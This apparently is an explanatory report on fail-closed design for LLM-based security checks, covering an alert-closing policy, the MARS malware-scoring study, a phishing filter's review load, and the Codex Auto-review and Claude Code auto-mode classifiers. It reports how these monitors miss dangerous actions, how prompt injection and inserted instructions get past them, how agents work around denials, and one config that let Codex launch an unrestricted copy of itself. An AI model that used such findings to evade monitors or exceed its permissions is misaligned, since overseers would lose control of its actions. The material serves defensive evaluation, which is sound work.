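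Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed attack events, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that stayed open. On three new periods it erased four attacks, meaning it closed every alert they had raised. The adaptive intruder erased none of the seven attacks it targeted in this pipeline. Seven is too few to be reassuring, because even a true success rate of 35% would produce no successes in seven attempts about one time in twenty.

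A policy on closing alerts can't catch an attack that never raised an alert. The pipeline detected 88% of attacks whose types were known when its developer tuned the rules, and 17% of attacks of other types.

### Computing the verdict from the model's claims

In a more drastic design, code decides the verdict instead of the model. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, compared two ways of judging whether a program file is malware. In the direct method, the model reads evidence extracted from the file and returns a label. In the claim method, the model lists its findings as claims, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and code computes the label from the list.

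Each category has a weight and each severity a multiplier. For example, suppose the model GLM-5.2 makes three claims about a file:

```
may start itself with the computer   severity 4    2.0 × 1.25 =  2.5
uses suspicious system functions     severity 3    2.2 × 1.00 =  2.2
carries a trusted signature          severity 3   −1.5 × 1.00 = −1.5

total         3.2
```

For this model, a total below 3.025 means "benign", a total from 3.025 up to 6.05 means "suspicious", and anything higher means "malicious". This file is suspicious. The arithmetic is fixed, but its inputs are still the model's judgements. If the model had given the signature a severity of 4, the total would be 2.825 and the file would be benign.

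The test used 597 harmless and 598 malicious files for Windows and Linux, and both methods received identical evidence. The table counts "suspicious" and "malicious" as alarms. Missed malware includes files for which the method returned no usable label:

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, claims | False alarms, direct / claims | Missed malware, direct / claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.1% | 72.0% | 65 / 43 | 17 / 292 |
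| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.9% | 85.2% | 7 / 59 | 125 / 118 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.8% | 84.4% | 3 / 51 | 47 / 135 |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.0% | 84.3% | 7 / 85 | 112 / 103 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.9% | 70.7% | 32 / 136 | 135 / 212 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.2% | 88.0% | 1 / 69 | 41 / 74 |

Direct classification was more accurate for all six models. On files where both methods gave a usable answer, its lead ranged from 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. Choosing the threshold using the test labels did not close the gap, so poor calibration alone can't explain it. The claim method led by 16.3 points with a model outside those six, Gemma3-27B, which its provider later withdrew, because direct classification flagged many harmless files.

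For two of the six models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemma4-31B, the better method depends on how much worse it is to miss malware than to raise a false alarm. With both, the claim method missed slightly less malware but raised many more false alarms. On this collection, where half the files are malicious, it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 7 times as bad as a false alarm for DeepSeek, or about 9 times for Gemma. If only 1% of files were malicious, those ratios would have to exceed about 740 and 860. The claim method missed only seven fewer malicious files with DeepSeek and nine fewer with Gemma, differences that could easily disappear in a second run.

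The test also supports failing closed. No model produced an answer with either method for eleven files, all of them malicious, apparently because their extracted evidence ran to several megabytes. A program that admitted files after an error would have let them all through, and a malware author could inflate a file's text on purpose.

#### What the claim records still offer

Choi recommends direct classification when an operator only needs a label. He values the claims for the record they leave. Anyone can see how much each claim added to the score, change a weight or threshold, and recompute old verdicts without calling the model again. His program reproduced all 9,456 archived verdicts exactly, including 2,366 from two models that were no longer available.

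He also applied MARS's default policy, which agreed with the tested policy on only 49.5% of the labels. An operator could examine those differences before adopting a new policy. If the model gives the label directly, the label can't be recomputed in the same way, although code could still apply a new rule to the model's confidence or explanation.

An exact record of the calculation does not show that the claims are true, and no expert checked them. Fixed scoring gave less consistent alarms than direct classification when Choi ran 59 files ten times with three of the models. This was true for each model on both Windows and Linux files.

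Removing the fields that listed suspicious indicators, such as web addresses, lowered the share of malware detected by 29.2 percentage points for the claim method and 10.0 for direct classification. Inserted instructions had no clear effect on either method when averaged across models. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, they made the claim method stop flagging 28 of the 44 malicious files it had previously caught, compared with none of 64 with GLM-5.2.

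### What each test can establish

The three systems give code different amounts of control over the outcome:

| | Fact-checking rules | Alert policy | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the code | Rejects some verdicts | Reverses some closures | Computes every verdict |
| Fallback | Abstention | Human review | "Unknown" if there are no claims |
| Rejected verdicts that were right | 10 of 24 | 7 of 21 | Not applicable |
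| Test material | Public benchmark claims | Simulated company | Real program files, half of them malicious |
| Adaptive attacker | No | Yes, in simulation | No, only fixed changes to the evidence |

The fact-checking audit shows most clearly what individual rules do, because it gives the verdict before and after each conversion, with a reference label to compare them against. It is good evidence that most of the verdicts a plausible rule removes can be correct. However, one badly designed trigger caused most of the loss, so the audit is weak evidence of how often this happens in other systems.

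Only the alert study tested a check against someone trying to defeat it. Its absolute numbers depend on a simulated company with complete logs and very frequent attacks. But the study compared results with and without the policy on the same alerts, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

MARS can't show whether adding a validator to a direct verdict helps, because its code replaces the verdict. It does show that moving the decision into code can lose information the model would have used. Its accuracy figures also need care, because a simple classifier that saw only each file's processor type, size and a few other basic properties did better on average than the claim method. A model could therefore score well here without understanding what a program does.

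None of the three tested its checks on verdicts from live traffic, where harmful items are rare and a false block affects someone trying to work. Canale came closest by using real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. With false alerts limited to 100 a day, his pipelines found the activity of a team simulating an attack only once, leaving almost no alerts for testing a model or a policy.

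## Keeping a fail-closed system usable

When the phishing filter blocks a page, an employee has to wait, give up or find another way to open it, and a reviewer may have to look at the block. If this happens too often, people approve blocked pages without reading them or switch the filter off. Its measured error rates then no longer reflect how well it protects the company.

### Outages and the review queue

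If the model's service goes down, a fail-closed filter blocks every page that needs a verdict. Most of the faults that cause such outages are unrelated to the page being checked. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, operations and the inference engine (the software that runs the model).

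The example used earlier to choose a fallback label had 2,080 failures a day. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 104 hours. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful work a day, the company needs 18 reviewers. With ten, it would clear 1,200 pages a day and the backlog would grow by 880. After 30 days, 26,400 pages would be waiting, and a newly blocked page would wait 22 days for review.

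Even 18 reviewers would need 51 days to catch up after a one-hour model outage. If the 100,000 daily items arrive evenly, the filter blocks about 4,080 more pages than usual during that hour, and reviewing them takes 204 hours. The team has 108 hours of review time a day, only four more than it normally needs.

The program should therefore not send pages blocked because of an outage to the human queue. Only about 1% of those pages are harmful, and the model can check them all once the service recovers. This doesn't help an employee who needed a page during the outage.

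### Reviewers who stop reading

The best evidence on reviewer fatigue comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asks the user for permission before most such actions. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

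Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a model reviews the requests instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who saw a dangerous command late may have differed from those who saw one early.

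The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their judgement to the model's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to just 943.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product. The testers also used a test environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects. The study is stronger evidence that people stop reading routine requests than that they would miss 86% of real dangers.

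Some users avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar problem among OpenAI's internal users of Codex, its coding agent. A sizable minority had permanently allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program. One configuration file let Codex start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

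However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Many of those rejections probably concern taste rather than safety, but the contrast suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit one folder and run local commands. It has to request approval for anything else. Auto-review sends that request to a second model, which approves or denies the action in place of the user.

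Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

In manual mode, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three. The proportions depend on the work and the sandbox settings, and the snapshot doesn't show how many approvals or denials were correct.

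On a sample of real requests from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of those that users had approved. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correctly denied, since people approve requests readily. On synthetic tests, it denied 90.3% of actions that went dangerously beyond the user's request and 99.3% of actions resulting from three kinds of prompt injection. Across all categories of injection, it denied 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues attribute this lower rate mainly to cases that the reviewer rated too minor to block.

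A later test for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, included 720 injection attempts against Codex. By Anthropic's figures, 19.03% (about 137) succeeded with full access and 5.83% (about 42) with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

#### Timeouts and denials

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the check fails closed if Codex can't build the reviewer's prompt, complete the review session or parse the answer. The action doesn't run after a timeout either, but Codex reports the timeout separately. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex also tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Otherwise, the agent might abandon a sound approach when it only needed to try again.

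After a denial, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround. It must then either take a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. At OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it receives.

Auto-review also has a circuit breaker, which ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten denials in the last 50 reviews of that turn. If false denials were independent and occurred 0.9% of the time, three particular reviews would all be false denials about once in 1.4 million cases. But real errors are not independent, because an agent may repeat a harmless action that the reviewer misunderstands. A tripped breaker therefore means that either the agent is persisting with something dangerous or the reviewer lacks some fact about the task.

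A user who disagrees with a denial can select the denied action and approve it for one retry. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions. The retry goes back to the reviewer along with the user's approval, but the reviewer can deny it again if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial.

This procedure applies only partly to a phishing filter. A developer usually knows whether she meant to delete a folder, so her approval is useful evidence, but an employee who insists that a login page is genuine may have believed the attacker.

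### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode lets Claude Code read files and edit the current project without review, and sends most riskier actions to a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original classifier, which received the user's messages and the agent's actions. The program removed the agent's explanations and the text the agent had read from files and web pages, so that neither could lead the classifier to approve an action.

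The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block if in doubt. The second reconsiders only the actions that the first stage blocked, and reasons about them before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for both:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
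| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 1% of the checked actions are dangerous in the same way as the 52 real ones, the second stage reduces the expected harm from both kinds of error combined, unless a missed action is more than about 77 times as bad as a false block. If 0.1% are dangerous, that threshold rises to about 780.

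The 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

At a 0.4% false-block rate, a long session with 200 checked actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false block if the errors were independent. Anthropic argues that this is tolerable because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way, so a false block requires only another attempt.

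Denials can still be frequent. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's development team reports a denial in about 10% of session transcripts. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but a classifier that blocked harmless actions at random could produce the same figure.

#### When the classifier blocks or is unavailable

Current versions of Claude Code handle a block based on a verdict differently from a missing verdict. After a block, the program notifies the user and lists the action, which the user can mark for a retry. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and the program goes back to asking the user about actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the requested action. At the published false-block rate, a harmless session would reach 20 blocks only after about 5,000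 checked actions.

An unattended job often has no user to ask. If it reaches either limit, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent continues the rest of the task. This keeps one false block from ending an overnight job, although the finished work may lack a necessary step.

If the classifier is unavailable, the program doesn't approve the action automatically. The agent usually tries again, and Anthropic advises users to continue with read-only tasks if the problem persists. Those tasks don't need the classifier, so the agent stays partly usable during an outage.

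Sometimes a separate safety filter stops the classifier from reading the conversation. Claude Code then denies the action but tells the agent that it hasn't been judged unsafe. Earlier versions sent the same message as for a real block and counted the failed review towards the pause. It no longer counts, so a fault in the review process doesn't look like repeated misconduct by the agent.

Many sessions use a review service on Anthropic's servers. If that service returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action, and it can stop the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. This limit is looser than the three-block rule, probably because a missing verdict is weaker evidence of danger than a denial.

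### The case for fewer false alarms

A check's recall is the share of real problems it detects, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Failing closed favours recall. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) favoured precision for a model that comments on proposed code changes. They accepted slightly more missed bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers bypass a defence that is slow or noisy.

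They value a comment by the harm it prevents, less the effort of checking it and the damage from a false alarm:

```
value = P(correct) × S − V − P(incorrect) × F

S = cost saved if the comment is correct
V = cost of checking the comment
F = damage done by a false alarm

The comment is worth making if  P(correct) > (V + F) / (S + F)
```

When V is zero, this is the earlier threshold B/(B + M), with F in place of B and S in place of M. Suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm does damage equivalent to another ten minutes. For a bug that would waste 20 minutes, the comment is worth making only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct. For a bug that would waste 1,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 1.5%. The formula therefore favours precision for small bugs and recall for serious ones.

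The earlier cost rule also leaves out how people react to repeated false alarms. Suppose a strict filter catches 95% of phishing pages, but 20% of employees bypass it. If those employees meet as many phishing pages as everyone else, the filter stops 76% of the company's total. A more precise filter that catches 85%, with 2% of employees bypassing it, stops 83%. The strict filter stops more only if fewer than about 12% of employees bypass it.

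Inside OpenAI, code authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which is good evidence that people read them. But Trębacz and colleagues don't report results from comparable teams with a noisier reviewer, so the figure doesn't measure how quickly false alarms would drive people away. The number of Claude Code and Codex users who bypass permission requests is better evidence of that effect.

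Their position applies most clearly to advice that people can ignore, especially if a later test or a colleague may catch what the model missed. It is weaker for an action that nobody can undo, such as sending a password to a thief. Trębacz and colleagues themselves reverse the priority when they train models to write code. They want automated checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, and they accept false alarms because no developer has to deal with each one.

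### Remedies and their costs

Attackers can also provoke blocks or delays on purpose. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Shield to Target* that a hard limit on the model's reasoning then only replaces one failure with another, because failing open lets unsafe actions through and failing closed denies service to legitimate users.

One remedy is to cap the number of failures per domain that go to reviewers each day, perhaps at five, and block the rest without review. This stops one broken or hostile website from filling the queue. However, a large supplier whose new login page causes the model's answers to fail validation would also reach the cap, and its customers would stay blocked. An attacker can also register more domains, and 400 of them would add 2,000 reviews a day, nearly doubling the queue.

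The filter can also have a simpler backup check for outages. This check could admit only domains in the company's register, as suggested earlier, which requires no model. Suppose the register covers 80% of harmless traffic and 5% of harmful traffic, with the harmful traffic coming from supplier websites that attackers have taken over. During the one-hour outage, the backup would reduce false blocks from 4,125 to 825 and admit about two harmful pages. If a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a false block, the loss falls from 4,125B to about 925B. The drawbacks are that the company admits pages the model might have flagged as dangerous, and that an attacker who controls a supplier's site has a reason to cause outages.

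A second model can also serve as the backup. If Anthropic's review service doesn't handle a session, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier. A backup model preserves more judgement than a register but requires extra model calls, and the same outage may stop both the review service and the classifier.

Blocks made without a verdict should expire. When one does, rerunning the checks, as suggested earlier, is safer than admitting the page automatically, which an attacker could exploit by waiting for the deadline. But like any retry, a rerun gives a phishing page another chance to pass.

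The program should therefore stop rerunning the check once it has a readable verdict that passes validation. If it also let "phishing" verdicts expire every hour, and the model wrongly answered "legitimate" 5% of the time, a phishing page would have about a 71% chance of getting through at least once in 24 independent attempts.

Appeals direct reviewers to the blocks people care about. If employees appealed a tenth of the 2,080 daily blocks, reviewers would need about 10 hours a day instead of 104. But if harmless and harmful pages drew appeals equally often, 1,782 false blocks a day would remain uncorrected. Some of these would matter, because employees who believe a false warning don't appeal it. To estimate how many false blocks there are, reviewers could also examine a random sample of 100 blocks a day, which would take another five hours.

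Appeals also need limits. In Claude Code, a user can clear some blocks by naming the exact action, but an organisation can define others that no user can clear within auto mode. A phishing filter could let employees clear a block on an unfamiliar newsletter themselves, but require a security reviewer for any page that asks for a password. Employees would then have to wait for a review even when a login page is safe, and they would occasionally open something harmful after clearing a block themselves.

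An appeal is also a poor way to correct a mistake that keeps recurring. Anthropic attributes repeated denials for one destination mostly to missing context and advises adding it to the classifier's list of trusted infrastructure. In the phishing filter, the equivalent is to add an entry to the register. Each entry means fewer future reviews, but someone has to verify it and remove it when the supplier changes domains.

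Finally, the operator can set an alarm on the fallback rate, the share of items that receive the fallback label. Trębacz and colleagues monitor similar measures for Auto-review, including denials, delays and user overrides. In the example, about 14 items receive the fallback label every ten minutes on average. If failures were independent and traffic constant, an alarm set at 28 such items in ten minutes would go off by chance about once a week and would detect a full outage within about half a minute.

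That threshold would miss a small attack. In the earlier cost example, 20 extra harmful failures a day can change which fallback label is cheaper, but they add only one item every 72 minutes. A lower threshold would catch smaller changes but interrupt the engineers more often, until they too stopped reading the alarms. Counting timeouts, refusals and failed citations separately would make a small change easier to notice, but each count needs its own threshold and adds false alarms.
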